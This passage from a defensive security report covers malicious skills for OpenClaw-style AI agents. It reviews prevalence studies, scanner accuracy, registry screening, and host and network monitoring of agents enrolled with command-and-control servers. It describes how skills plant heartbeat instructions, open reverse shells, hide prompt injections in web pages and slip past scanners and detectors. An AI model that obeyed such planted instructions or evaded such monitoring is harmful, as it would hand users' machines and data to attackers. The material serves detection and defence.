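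The researchers regard 157 as a lower bound. They re-examined 413 of the 4,130 rejected candidates and found that about 2 per cent were attacks that needed several sessions to take effect, which would suggest roughly 80 more among all the rejected candidates. Another 93 per cent of the sample contained triggers that had not fired during the test. The study does not establish how many of those were malicious, so the true total could be a little above 157 or many times higher.

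Some of the 157 skills opened reverse shells. One was a calculator, and another was a presentation skill that opened a shell every 30 seconds. But the study's list of attack techniques doesn't include command and control, so it has no figure to compare with the three skills that Etteib and colleagues found.

In a third study, *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the registry SkillsMP in February 2026. They found 520 that leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 through malice. If the sample is representative, the whole registry had about 830 malicious skills of this kind. The estimate excludes skills that attack the user without exposing credentials.

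The count in this study also depends heavily on how command and control is defined. Of the 83 malicious skills, 55 (about two thirds) belonged to a category that includes reverse shells and other backdoors for running code remotely, so a broad definition could cover up to 55 skills. Only one skill belonged to the category that covers C2 check-ins and planted login keys.

Liu and colleagues also searched SkillsMP and confirmed 136 malicious skills among 73,193, or 0.19 per cent. Chen and colleagues found 0.49 per cent about a month later. By then the registry had more than doubled in size, and the two studies used different methods, so the figures are not good evidence of a rising rate. Copying also complicates the comparison, as Chen and colleagues traced one C2 payload to 330 files in 70 code repositories, under 15 different skill names.

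In early February 2026, Snyk researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub. They had scanned 3,984 skills and found at least one critical problem in 534 of them (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*). They did not have time to review every flagged skill, so 76 is not a full count.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, instead looked for malicious skills that ClawHub had failed to block between February and May 2026, and described five. Two led to macOS password stealers that connected to C2 servers, and a third hid an installer for similar malware in a file so large that some scanners would skip it. The last two used agents to make money for their publishers. One, money-radar, gave financial advice containing the publisher's referral links. The other, letssendit, had agents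 pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet as part of a scheme to inflate the price of a new token.

The most recent figure is from November 2026, when Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* reported that the security company Acronis had identified more than 575 skills posing as utilities. The skills delivered trojans, cryptocurrency miners and password stealers. Attackers often control trojans through a C2 server, but the article does not report how many of these trojans used one, or how many skills Acronis examined.

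| Source | Skills examined | What the number counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 on three registries | Malicious skills confirmed among those flagged | 131 |
| Etteib and colleagues | The same | Disguised skills whose main goal was C2 or a remote tunnel | 3 |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two registries | Skills that behaved maliciously in a test run | 157 |
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 sampled from one registry | Malicious skills that leaked credentials | 83 |
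| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, nearly all from ClawHub | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 76 |
| Unit 42 | Not stated | Malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked | 5 |
| Acronis, in Help Net Security | Not stated | OpenClaw skills that delivered malware | More than 575 |

Adding these numbers would count some skills twice. Two studies searched SkillsMP within weeks of each other, and several others covered ClawHub while the same campaigns were active there. The total would also mix skills that researchers had watched run with skills they had only read.

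### How Locate-and-Judge works

Etteib and colleagues built their scanner, Locate-and-Judge, to search a whole registry with little computation. A powerful language model can read every skill in full, but longer text takes more computation. Locate-and-Judge uses a very small model to choose a few passages and passes only those to a more capable one.

1. A parser divides the skill into passages, such as headings, paragraphs, list items and blocks of code.
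2. The small model reads the whole skill. Its prompt asks it to understand the instructions, not to decide whether they are malicious.
3. The scanner measures how much attention each passage receives and keeps the top five.
4. The larger model reads each of the five with a little surrounding text and estimates the probability that it contains a malicious instruction.
5. If the highest of the five estimates exceeds a fixed threshold, the scanner flags the skill.

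Attention here means a set of weights inside a language model that determine how strongly each token draws on the others. For the registry search, the scanner scored each passage as follows:

token score = (sum of the attention weights on the token) / (layers × heads × prompt tokens)

passage score = Σ token scores

The weights come from all the attention heads (parallel units within a layer) in the model's last four layers, and from the tokens of a prompt placed after the skill. The researchers reason that a malicious instruction can work only if the agent's model attends to it, so it should rank among the most important instructions even in a file made up entirely of instructions.

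In the laboratory, the researchers tested the scanner on 141 skills, 21 of which contained a planted attack. The small model ranked the planted passage among the top five in 86 per cent of the malicious skills and among the top ten in 95 per cent. But the larger model often classified the planted passage as harmless. The complete scanner detected 52 per cent of the malicious skills when the larger model checked five passages and 57 per cent when it checked ten, with no false alarms.

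Those percentages correspond to 11 and 12 skills out of 21. When the larger model read every passage, it found 10. Differences this small don't show that choosing passages improves detection, but they suggest that it doesn't reduce detection much. Scanning the entire collection this way cost an estimated $34, compared with $76 for having the same model read each skill in full.

Of the 131 confirmed malicious skills, Locate-and-Judge missed 22 that the full reading caught. Thirteen of these were installers whose malicious command was a single line that the parser had not separated from the surrounding text. The researchers recommend a second, full reading to catch them.

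### How do scanners compare?

Etteib and colleagues compared Locate-and-Judge with two production scanners on 78 of the reviewed skills, 65 of them malicious. Locate-and-Judge found 62 of the 65. NVIDIA's SkillSpector found 13, and Cisco's Skill Scanner found 10.

The result looks far better than the 52 per cent in the laboratory, but the choice of skills may favour Locate-and-Judge. All 78 came from skills that either Locate-and-Judge or the full reading by its larger model had flagged. The sample therefore excludes any malicious skill that both missed, even if SkillSpector or Cisco's scanner would have caught it.

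All but seven of the 65 were obviously malicious. Of those seven, Locate-and-Judge found four, Cisco's scanner one and SkillSpector none. Locate-and-Judge also wrongly flagged seven of the 13 harmless skills, while SkillSpector flagged one and Cisco's scanner none. The harmless skills had come from the flagged group too, so this result probably overstates how often Locate-and-Judge raises false alarms on ordinary skills.

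The two production scanners may also have been running in their weaker mode, which uses fixed rules without the optional language model. Etteib and colleagues describe them as keyword scanners. In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested both modes on the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, along with 299 harmless ones. With rules alone, Cisco's scanner found 7 per cent of the malicious skills. With a small language model added, it found 82 per cent but also flagged 26 per cent of the harmless skills. SkillSpector's detection rate rose only from 16 to 21 per cent.

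Guo and colleagues found the same trade-off in a larger test of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The full version of Sentry's scanner, which uses a language model, caught 98 per cent of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 937 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 93 per cent and wrongly flagged 1,465. VirusTotal caught 22 per cent but wrongly flagged only four.

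False alarms matter more on a real registry, where malicious skills are rare. Suppose 50 in every 10,000 skills are malicious, close to the rate Chen and colleagues found. At the error rates in this test, Cisco's scanner would catch 46 of the 50 but also flag more than 3,600 harmless skills. VirusTotal would catch 11 and flag about 10 harmless ones. A registry could block everything VirusTotal flags, but it would need many reviewers to check the skills flagged by Cisco's scanner.

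The choice of test skills can reverse the ranking. On the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public sources, VirusTotal's detection rate rose to 88 per cent. Most of those skills delivered malware through a fake prerequisite, which VirusTotal recognised almost every time. It detected only 9 per cent of the collection's skills that stole credentials by other means.

Scanners are more likely to catch reverse shells than enrolment, because a shell usually needs recognisable code, while enrolment can consist of one ordinary web request and a sentence about checking for updates. Cisco's fixed rules caught about 70 per cent of the reverse-shell skills in the same test. Guo and colleagues did not include enrolment among the 15 malicious behaviours they tested, so their results give no detection rate for it.

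### What reading a skill before installation can't settle

A reader of ClawSwarm 2.0.0 can't know what instructions its server will send later. The same is true of the skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined. The skill's heartbeat has the agent check for a new version and download it. They warn that Moltbook's operator could use this to hijack the agents of all its users, 1.5 million by their count, but they do not accuse the operator of doing so.

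Code that a skill downloads when it runs, like the command behind better-polymarket's reverse shell, creates the same problem. Even if a reviewer requests the code from the server, the server may return different code later.

A server can also change its behaviour while the skill and the web address stay the same. It might send harmless data until many people have installed the skill, or send different data to different visitors. The money-radar skill fetched a list of about 60 financial products before answering any question. Its publisher could change the recommended products and links without publishing a new version of the skill.

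Running the skill in a closed container reveals more, but only about what happens during the test. Liu and colleagues stopped each run after 60 seconds and acknowledge that some malware may recognise a test environment and stay inactive. Scanners are also limited because they usually examine one skill at a time. Etteib and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking skill can instruct the agent to install a second, malicious one.

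A careful reader can still tell whether a skill depends on outside content and whether its description mentions this. A calculator that contacts an unfamiliar server deserves suspicion even if nobody can find out what the server will send. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 115 had features that their descriptions did not mention, most commonly undocumented network addresses.

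Refusing every skill that fetches outside data would be too strict for most users, because a weather skill, for example, needs current forecasts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found instructions or code loaded from outside in 2.9 per cent of ClawHub skills and 21 per cent of confirmed malicious ones. They advise developers to put everything a skill needs in its own files and distribute updates through the registry. The registry could then review each change, but a fetched forecast or web page could still contain a prompt injection.

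### What has registry screening improved since February 2026?

In early February 2026, ClawHub required only that publishers have a GitHub account at least a week old, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). After Koi's audit, ClawHub let signed-in users report suspicious skills and then added the VirusTotal scans.

According to OpenClaw's announcement, these scans ran separately from publication, so a skill could appear on the site before its scan result arrived. OpenClaw acknowledged from the start that virus signatures would not catch malicious instructions written in ordinary language.

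ClawHub later added its own review, ClawScan, but some known tricks still got through. In mid-May, Unit 42 found that ClawHub had passed one of the two skills leading to password stealers and given no verdict on the other. Both used a fake prerequisite, like more than 300 skills in Koi's audit three months earlier. The skill with the oversized file was still available, although the security company JFrog had publicly reported it in March. After Unit 42 reported all five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned their publishers.

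In June, ClawHub began collaborating with NVIDIA and described a stricter review process. According to OpenClaw, ClawScan now reviews each new version of a skill before it appears in the catalogue. A language model rates the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious, using the publisher's history and the results from VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a scanner for dangerous code patterns. Every published skill also gets a Skill Card, which lists its publisher, its abilities and the scan results. ClawHub checks this information itself rather than relying on the publisher's description.

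Scanners rarely flag the same skills, so it makes sense to use several. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of three scanners for 67,453 skills in a snapshot from May 31. Only 468 skills, or 0.7 per cent, were flagged by all three. Of the skills with at least one flag, 82 per cent were flagged by only one scanner.

ClawScan rated 206 of these skills as malicious and 25,504, or 38 per cent, as suspicious. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, stress that these are automated verdicts, not an estimate of how many skills are malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 and SkillSpector only 14, though SkillSpector had flagged three quarters of the skills rated suspicious.

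SkillSpector is the scanner most likely to detect skills that enrol agents through written instructions, as it did with ClawSwarm, but its findings alone do not block a skill. These skills are therefore more likely to get a warning than a ban. More than a third of all skills are marked suspicious, so many users will probably learn to ignore the warning.

It is hard to tell how much the June changes have helped. Unit 42's investigation had ended by then, and the November report of Acronis's count does not include when the 575 skills were published or whether ClawHub had blocked them. When Koc and colleagues did their study, ClawHub had proposed signing skills but had not yet done so. A signature would let users confirm that their copy matches the version the registry reviewed, but it would not cover anything the skill downloads afterwards.

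## How can outbound connections from an agent host be monitored?

Scanning a skill before installation can't reveal the tasks a server will send later, but the agent has to open a connection to receive them. A defender can record that connection and work out which program opened it, which tool call started the program, and whether a user asked for any of it.

Monitoring an agent host's outbound connections requires knowing which machines run agents. In *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)*, a note for the SANS Internet Storm Center, Ullrich (2026) points to a script from the security company Knostic that searches a computer for OpenClaw's usual files and containers. Finding OpenClaw from the network is harder because its copies don't all connect to one central server, and each contacts the chat services and models its owner has chosen. Ullrich doubts that network detection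 would work well without decrypting the traffic.

### Where to observe a connection

| Observation point | What it shows | What encryption hides | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS queries | The name a machine looked up, and when | The query itself, if the machine uses encrypted DNS | A list of the sites people visit |
| Connection records | Both addresses, the start time, the duration and the amount of data | The content, and sometimes the site's name | Working hours and the services people use |
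| Web proxy | The site's name and, with decryption, every request and reply | The content, unless the proxy decrypts it | With decryption, passwords, messages and documents |
| Process records on the host | The program, its parent, its user account and often its full command | The content of the program's traffic | File names, and any passwords typed into commands |
| The agent's log | Prompts, tool calls and their results | Nothing, if the agent program writes the log | Potentially everything the user shares with the agent |

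The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Logs of DNS traffic take little storage because there is so little of it. *Monitoring Security of Enterprise Hosts via DNS Data Analysis* (2022) examined an hour of traffic on a campus network and found that DNS made up 2 million of 3.2 billion packets, or less than 0.1 per cent. But a lookup doesn't prove that a connection followed. The DNS replies pointed to 14 C2 servers, and machines on the campus exchanged traffic with only five of them. Computers also reuse recent answers, so an agent that checks in 48 times a day may cause far fewer than 48 lookups.

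A machine can also send its DNS lookups inside ordinary encrypted web traffic, a method called DNS over HTTPS. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1572 Protocol Tunneling Mappings*, attackers can use this to hide lookups of their C2 servers. Connection records still show the connection to the server, but perhaps not the server's name. The opening message of an encrypted connection traditionally includes the site's name in readable form, but a newer feature called encrypted Client Hello hides that too.

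Connection records kept on the network identify a machine only by its address, which several devices may share. In the campus study, 17 apparent hosts had exchanged traffic with C2 servers, but seven of them were WiFi gateways with other devices behind them. Agents in containers are also hard to tell apart in these records when they share their host's address.

If an organisation installs its own certificate on its machines, its web proxy can decrypt the traffic that passes through it. Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, compared monitoring with and without this decryption, using simulated agents that called remote tools through MCP. Without decryption, network sensors recorded little more than addresses, ports, timing and the opening handshake. With decryption, they recorded tool names and the details of each call, which could include terminal commands, database queries and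 file paths.

A decrypting proxy would let a defender read the document that ClawSwarm's server sends at each heartbeat. It would also let the proxy's administrator read the mailbox that the agent manages, which is a serious loss of privacy for a household or a small office. A reverse shell may bypass the proxy unless the firewall blocks direct connections.

Process records identify the program that made a connection. Monitoring software has to record each program as it starts, because a command that fetches one web page may finish in under a second. An attacker with administrator rights could switch the monitoring off, so the host should send its records to another machine immediately.

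Of the five, only the agent's own log can show why the agent made a connection. VirusTotal recommends logging every tool call and outbound request, and Embrace The Red considers prompt logs essential for understanding an incident afterwards. Ullrich also describes a Knostic plugin for OpenClaw that records tool calls, model requests and sessions. The plugin removes sensitive text, links the entries cryptographically so that later changes can be detected, and can forward them to a central log. Forwarding is important because OpenClaw stored its logs in a folder whose contents could be altered, according to *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), which examined the code in March.

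Even a complete agent log will miss commands typed into a reverse shell, although process records may include them.

Prompt logs are probably the most sensitive of these records, since an agent that answers email will copy private messages into them. An organisation could collect connection and process records continuously, but delete prompts after a few weeks and let staff open them only to investigate an alert. Prompts should be kept long enough to cover the installation of recent skills, or investigators will no longer be able to use them to trace where a suspicious instruction came from.

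### Joining a connection to the request behind it

One of these records is usually not enough on its own. A firewall log may contain a connection to an unknown server at 3:30 a.m., while the agent's log contains a shell command that fetches a document. The defender has to establish that the two entries belong to the same event.

1. Take the time, the destination and the host's port number from the connection record.
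2. Find the process on the host that was using that port at that time.
3. Trace the process's parent, then that process's parent, and so on, to see whether the agent program started the chain.
4. Compare commands and times to find the tool call that launched the process.
5. Check what the model had read before making the call, including skills, context files and the user's last message.

The result could look like this record, in which all the values are invented:

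| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | March 14, 03:30:02 | Connection record |
| Host | laptop-17 | Connection record |
| Destination | tasks.example, port 443 | DNS and connection records |
| Data | 1 KB sent, 4 KB received | Connection record |
| Process | curl, number 48213 | Process record |
| Started by | A shell, started by the OpenClaw Gateway | Process record |
| Tool call | Shell command that fetches a document | Agent's log |
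| User request | None; scheduled heartbeat | Agent's log |
| Instruction | Line in HEARTBEAT.md, added March 12, 16:42 | Agent's log and file monitoring |
| Skill in use when the line was added | photo-renamer, installed March 12, 16:40 | Agent's log |
| First contact with this destination | March 12, 16:41 | DNS records |

Curl is commonly used to fetch web pages, and encrypted websites normally use port 443, so the first half of the record looks harmless. The second half shows that no user asked for the connection and that it began one minute after someone installed a skill for renaming photographs. This doesn't prove the server is hostile, but the owner then knows which file and which skill to read next.

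Joining firewall records to host records can fail in several ways. If the clocks on the firewall and the host differ by a minute, the wrong tool call may appear to match. Operating systems reuse process numbers, so identifying a process requires both its number and its start time. A router may change the host's port number. If the agent uses a built-in web tool instead of the shell, the agent program opens the connection itself, so the process record looks the same for every site it visits and only the log of tool calls can distinguish them.

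The link to a particular skill is the least certain part. The log can show that the model opened three skills before making a request, but it can't show which sentence the model acted on. If the server's address appears in only one of the three skills, the defender has much stronger evidence that this skill led to the request.

### Tools that make the link automatically

Researchers have built Linux tools that do some of this joining. The tools use eBPF, a feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and they don't require changes to the agent.

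*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that records an agent's conversation with its model, just before encryption and just after decryption, along with the processes, files and connections on the host. The tool uses three signals to link a model's response to a later action: whether the agent's process or one of its descendants performed the action, whether the action occurred within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and whether details match, such as a web address that appears in both the response and a command.

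In one test, the researchers told an agent to build a software project whose documentation led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent a system file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and a second language model identified the sequence as a likely attack because the agent's actions did not fit its stated task. Investigators need this kind of explanation, but the result comes from a single staged attack.

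The short time window makes it hard to detect the attacks described earlier, in which an instruction or a scheduled job may wait for hours. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching a label to each exchange with the model. The label passes to any process the agent starts and any file it writes. If another program later opens the file, the label passes to that program and its connections.

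In one test of AgentLoupe, an agent had installed an hourly job to open a reverse shell. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler ran the job without the agent's involvement. An ordinary agent log would have recorded the installation but not the shell, while an ordinary system log would have recorded the shell but not the conversation that led to it. AgentLoupe traced the shell and its network connection back to that conversation. In a second test, it traced a command in one session to a line that another session had written into AGENTS.md.

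If every program that opens a labelled file passes the label on, much of the machine's activity may soon appear to come from one conversation. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and separately recording its connection to the old label. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often the tool makes false links or misses real ones.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) takes a narrower approach that may suit owners who don't want to record prompts. It tracks processes and ordinary files but doesn't read the agent's conversation or try to work out its purpose. It could show that an agent wrote a script and another program later read it, but the defender would need other records to learn about network connections or the user's request.

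| Tool | What it links | Extra running time in tests | Evidence that the links are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Model responses, processes, files and connections | 0.4 to 4.9% | Case studies |
| AgentLoupe | The same, including delayed actions through files | 4.5 to 8.0% | Two case studies |
| Agent-Warden | Processes and files | 0.2 to 3.5% | One controlled scenario |

The slowdown seems acceptable for most uses. It is unknown how often such tools would raise an alarm on a real agent host over several months, and these prototypes don't help the many people who run agents on Macs or Windows computers.

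### Signs of enrolment

An early sign that a skill has connected an agent to a command-and-control server or remote tunnel is that the host contacts a new destination soon after the skill is installed. To spot this, defenders need a record of the host's earlier destinations and of when each skill was installed. Most of these connections will be harmless, but they are more suspicious when the skill has little reason to use the network, such as one that renames photos.

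Regular contact with no user present is more suspicious. OpenClaw's heartbeat contacts the model provider even in normal operation, so the defender should look for an additional destination that recurs at the same times. This is easiest at night and on weekends, when there are fewer user requests. The defender can then check the agent's log to confirm that a heartbeat or scheduled job caused the contact.

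Changes to context files can reveal enrolment before the second check-in. File-monitoring software stores a fingerprint of each file and reports when it changes. Embrace The Red recommends monitoring configuration files and skills this way, and keeping an inventory of which OpenClaw variants run where. Keeping the old text of HEARTBEAT.md and AGENTS.md as well lets a reviewer see which line was added. File monitoring would also work against an agent that checks in only once a week, when its connections would show little regularity to measure.

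The order of recorded events can show that an agent has enrolled in a network. An agent following ClawSwarm's written procedure, for example, would send a registration request, create a credentials file, add an entry to HEARTBEAT.md and then send repeated requests to the same server. The sequence would be the same if the owner had knowingly joined, so the records cannot show whether the owner agreed to the enrolment.

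### Measuring regularity

An agent that wakes on a timer will contact its server at nearly equal intervals. A simple measure of this is the standard deviation of the intervals, which expresses how far they typically lie from their average, divided by the average itself:

regularity score = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

A score near 0 means the intervals are almost equal. Dividing by the mean makes half-hourly and four-hourly check-ins comparable.

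Suppose a host contacts one server five times, at intervals of 29, 30, 31 and 30 minutes. The mean is 30, and the intervals differ from it by −1, 0, 1 and 0. The squares of these differences average 0.5. The square root of 0.5 is about 0.71, and dividing it by the mean gives a score of about 0.02.

Another server receives contacts at intervals of 2, 55, 9 and 54 minutes. The mean is again 30, so counting contacts per hour would not distinguish the two servers. But the squared differences from the mean average 606.5, the standard deviation is about 24.6, and the score is about 0.82. This irregular timing looks more like a person or an agent working on changing requests.

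*Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) uses the standard deviation of the intervals between connections as one of several signs of a botnet. A low standard deviation isn't enough on its own, because legitimate heartbeats, mail programs and update checks also connect at regular intervals. It helps analysts decide which connections to examine first, and they then need the joined record to find out what caused them.

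Regular connections can look irregular if a laptop sleeps between them. Intervals of 30, 30, 30 and 480 minutes give a score of about 1.37, even though the agent connected every 30 minutes while the laptop was awake. The defender can exclude periods when the host was asleep or off, or use a measure based on medians, which one long gap hardly affects. RITA, a free tool that scores network connections for regularity, uses a median-based measure.

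Four intervals are also too few to judge confidently. A check-in every half hour produces 48 contacts in a day, but a check-in every four hours takes about a week to produce 42.

### What have studies of beacon detection measured?

Security researchers call regular contact with a C2 server beaconing. In *Global Analysis with Aggregation-based Beaconing Detection across Large Campus Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) looked for it on two campus networks where users contacted more than 500,000 domain names a day. More than 15,000 of these domains showed a periodic pattern, which was too many to investigate. The researchers therefore ranked them using other information, such as each domain's history, and passed an average of ten cases a day to analysts.

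Zhang and colleagues identified 1,387 malicious domains in more than 75 billion connections over ten months. VirusTotal did not yet list 781 of them as malicious at the time, so checking destinations only against known bad addresses would have missed more than half of them. Regularity was only one part of the ranking used to find them.

Evidence from company networks also suggests that regular contact with a domain is not enough on its own to identify malicious traffic. *MORTON* (Daihes, Tzaban and colleagues, 2020) compared three detection methods on a week of DNS records from about 20,000 users at two companies. Baywatch, which looks for periodic contact between a device and a domain, flagged 365 device-domain pairs, of which the researchers could confirm 19 per cent as malicious. One false alarm was a stock-trading tool that looked up its server every two minutes. The paper's own system,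 also called MORTON, was trained on examples of malicious beaconing. It flagged 77 devices, 62 per cent of which had contacted a known malicious domain.

The gap between 62 and 19 per cent probably exaggerates MORTON's advantage. Baywatch had to identify the right domain, whereas for MORTON the researchers checked every domain that a flagged device had contacted, which gave more chances of a match. In a separate test with simulated malware, MORTON detected 77 per cent of the infected devices and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others.

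The size and direction of traffic can help identify malicious connections when encryption hides their content. *Striking Back At Cobalt* (Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) studied Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing defences that criminals also use. Cobalt Strike can disguise its check-ins as visits to sites such as Amazon. A classifier trained on connection records alone achieved average F1 scores between 0.78 and 1. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attacks detected, and a score of 1 is perfect.

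Check-ins without orders stood out because they were small and always the same size. Data theft stood out because the victim's machine sent more data than it received, which is unusual in web browsing. On recordings of real attacks, the classifier scored 0.99 when its training had included the same disguise and lower when it had not.

These clues may be weaker for agents. The personal documents that ClawSwarm's server sends, for example, will vary in length. Agents also send large amounts of text to their model providers in normal use, so a rule about outgoing data would raise false alarms unless it excluded those providers.

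Of these network studies, only Sohail's uses agent-like traffic, and its result is hard to interpret. It covered 11 simulated traffic patterns, including human browsing, ordinary C2 malware and several kinds of MCP use. RITA gave every pattern a score of zero, including the ordinary C2 malware. Sohail attributes the zeros for agents to the irregular pauses while a model generates its next step, and concludes that existing tools have a blind spot.

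However, the simulated malware also scored zero, and Sohail explains that those runs contained too few connections for RITA to calculate a score. Each run lasted only 60 seconds, so some of the agent runs may also have had too few connections, and none could include two half-hourly check-ins. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether RITA would detect an enrolled agent in a full day of traffic.

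A second sensor, Suricata, compared the traffic with more than 44,000 rules for known threats and raised no alert for malware or C2. Because the simulated tool calls were harmless, this mainly shows that the rules did not raise false alarms. Sohail proposes that MCP connections carry an identifier in the opening handshake, so that a firewall could recognise them without decrypting them. This would make legitimate tool use easier to sort, but it wouldn't label a skill's ordinary web requests.

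None of these studies provides a detection rate for agents enrolled through skills. To measure one, researchers would have to record agents for days, with and without a malicious heartbeat entry, while people used them for real work.

### Signs of a shell or tunnel

Agents routinely start shells, so a shell started by an agent is less alarming than one started by a word processor. It is suspicious when it has its own internet connection and keeps running after the tool call that started it has ended, like the hidden shell in better-polymarket. Monitoring software has to record a shell's parent process when the shell starts, because the operating system assigns a new parent if the original exits.

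*Behavior-Chain Detection for Remote Access Tools (Tool-Agnostic)* (2025), part of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attacks on computer systems, suggests looking for a sequence of events in which a remote-access program starts, arranges to run again later, opens a long-lived outbound connection and launches a shell or file manager. By default, the Windows version looks for these events within 15 minutes of each other, but defenders can change the period. The job in AgentLoupe's test ran hourly, so defenders may need a longer period for agents, or may need to link the events through the file the agent wrote.

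A new tunnel client is often easier to notice than the tunnel's traffic, but it may be legitimate software. MITRE ATT&CK's *Remote Access Tools* (2018, last updated May 2026) lists attackers who used the tunnelling service ngrok and the terminal-sharing program tmate. Antivirus software has no reason to treat such programs as malware, so the defender needs a list of the ones staff are allowed to use.

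Elastic's detection rule *Potential Protocol Tunneling via Cloudflared* raises an alert when Cloudflare's client starts on Windows with an instruction to open a tunnel. Elastic warns that legitimate use by developers will also trigger the rule and suggests exempting approved users or program locations. On an agent host, the exemption should not cover the agent's own account, or a malicious skill could open a tunnel without raising an alert.

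For other tunnels, MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Protocol Tunneling accross OS platforms* (2025) recommends linking process starts to the network connections that follow them. It also recommends checking for connections that carry far more data in one direction than the other, and for traffic that doesn't match its port.

Long-lived connections are common on agent hosts, since OpenClaw's Gateway may keep connections to chat services open all day. Monitoring therefore has to consider a connection's process and destination as well as its duration. A weather script, for example, has no need for a six-hour connection. Some network monitors log a connection only when it closes, so a tunnel that is still open may be missing from the log.

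An owner without monitoring software can use the operating system to list open connections and the programs using them. This will usually reveal an active shell or tunnel. It will probably miss an enrolled agent, whose check-in may last only a second or two, so the owner should also read HEARTBEAT.md and the session transcripts.

### How many alerts would be false?

As with registry scanners, even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alerts if few hosts are enrolled. Suppose that an organisation has 1,000 agent hosts, three of which are enrolled with a hostile server. Its detector catches 95 per cent of enrolled hosts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. These invented figures give:

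true alerts = 3 × 0.95 = 2.85, or about 3

false alerts = 997 × 0.02 = 19.94, or about 20

Only about one alert in eight would be correct. If the detector produced this many alerts every day and each took half an hour to check, the checks would take more than 11 hours a day. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would barely change this, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2 per cent would leave about two false alerts.

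The organisation can further reduce the number of hosts to investigate by requiring a second sign, such as an unexpected change to a context file. If this second test had the same error rates as the first and the two made mistakes independently, together they would flag an average of 2.7 enrolled hosts and 0.4 harmless ones. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because the mistakes would overlap: installing one legitimate skill can cause both a new connection and a new heartbeat entry. The organisation would also miss any enrolled agent that showed only one of the signs.

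Familiar software causes many of the false alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), which examines the network rules used in security operations centres, reports that harmless programs add considerably to analysts' work. It recommends exempting known software and limiting alerts to one per machine within a set period.

Exceptions for agents should be narrow. Excluding the Gateway's connections to its configured model provider would remove a lot of harmless regular traffic, but it would also hide any misuse of that service. Excluding everything the agent does would hide its check-ins with a hostile server. A limit on repeated alerts should apply to each destination separately, so that an alert about a routine update check doesn't suppress a later one about an unknown server.

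## Which outbound connections should be blocked, and what does blocking miss?

Default-deny egress blocks every outbound connection to a destination that isn't on an allowlist, so it can stop a harmful order from reaching an enrolled agent. Monitoring usually detects a connection after it has happened, and a single check-in can deliver such an order. Default-deny egress would have cut off both ClawSwarm's check-ins and better-polymarket's reverse shell, unless someone had added their servers to the allowlist. But it can't stop orders that arrive through a service the agent is supposed to use, and the allowlist is hard to maintain when an agent needs many websites.

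### One permitted and one refused connection

The agent runs in a closed environment and can make outbound connections only through a proxy. The proxy keeps the allowlist outside that environment, where the agent can't edit it.

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw agents, works this way. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* lists the destinations NemoClaw permits by default, and NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices* explains how OpenShell, the underlying sandbox, checks each connection. Suppose OpenClaw downloads a plug-in from the npm registry, a public collection of JavaScript software.

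1. OpenClaw asks for a connection to the registry. The request goes to the proxy, because the sandbox's private network leads nowhere else.
2. The proxy asks the operating system which program made the request. It also compares the program file's fingerprint with the one it recorded when the program first connected, in case someone has replaced the file.
3. The proxy looks for a rule that matches the host, the port and the program. It finds one for the npm registry, port 443 and OpenClaw.
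4. The proxy looks up the registry's numerical address and confirms that it isn't an address on the internal network.
5. The proxy decrypts the request and checks its method, the part that distinguishes fetching from sending. The rule permits only GET, the usual method for fetching, so the proxy forwards the request and returns the plug-in.

Suppose a skill for renaming photographs includes instructions for the same agent to register with tasks.example. The agent runs curl, and the request reaches the proxy as before, but no rule lists that host, so the proxy refuses the connection, logs it, and shows the operator the host, port and program. The agent can't register unless the operator approves the connection.

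The skill may still have added its line to HEARTBEAT.md. If so, the agent will try again at every heartbeat, and the log will show a refused request every half hour. These should be much easier to notice than successful requests.

A reverse shell normally tries to connect straight to the attacker's machine, but the sandbox has no direct route to it. A tunnel client can't reach its relay unless the relay is on the allowlist. Outbound rules don't stop an attacker from using a planted SSH key to log in to a server with a public address, because that connection is inbound.

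The proxy has to be the only exit even when something breaks. According to Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Desktop app, if an administrator sets a fixed proxy and the proxy is down, the app's requests fail. But if the administrator instead supplies a script that selects a proxy and the app can't download the script, the app connects directly. Anthropic suggests adding rules on the network itself where a direct connection would be unacceptable.

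### What should a rule compare?

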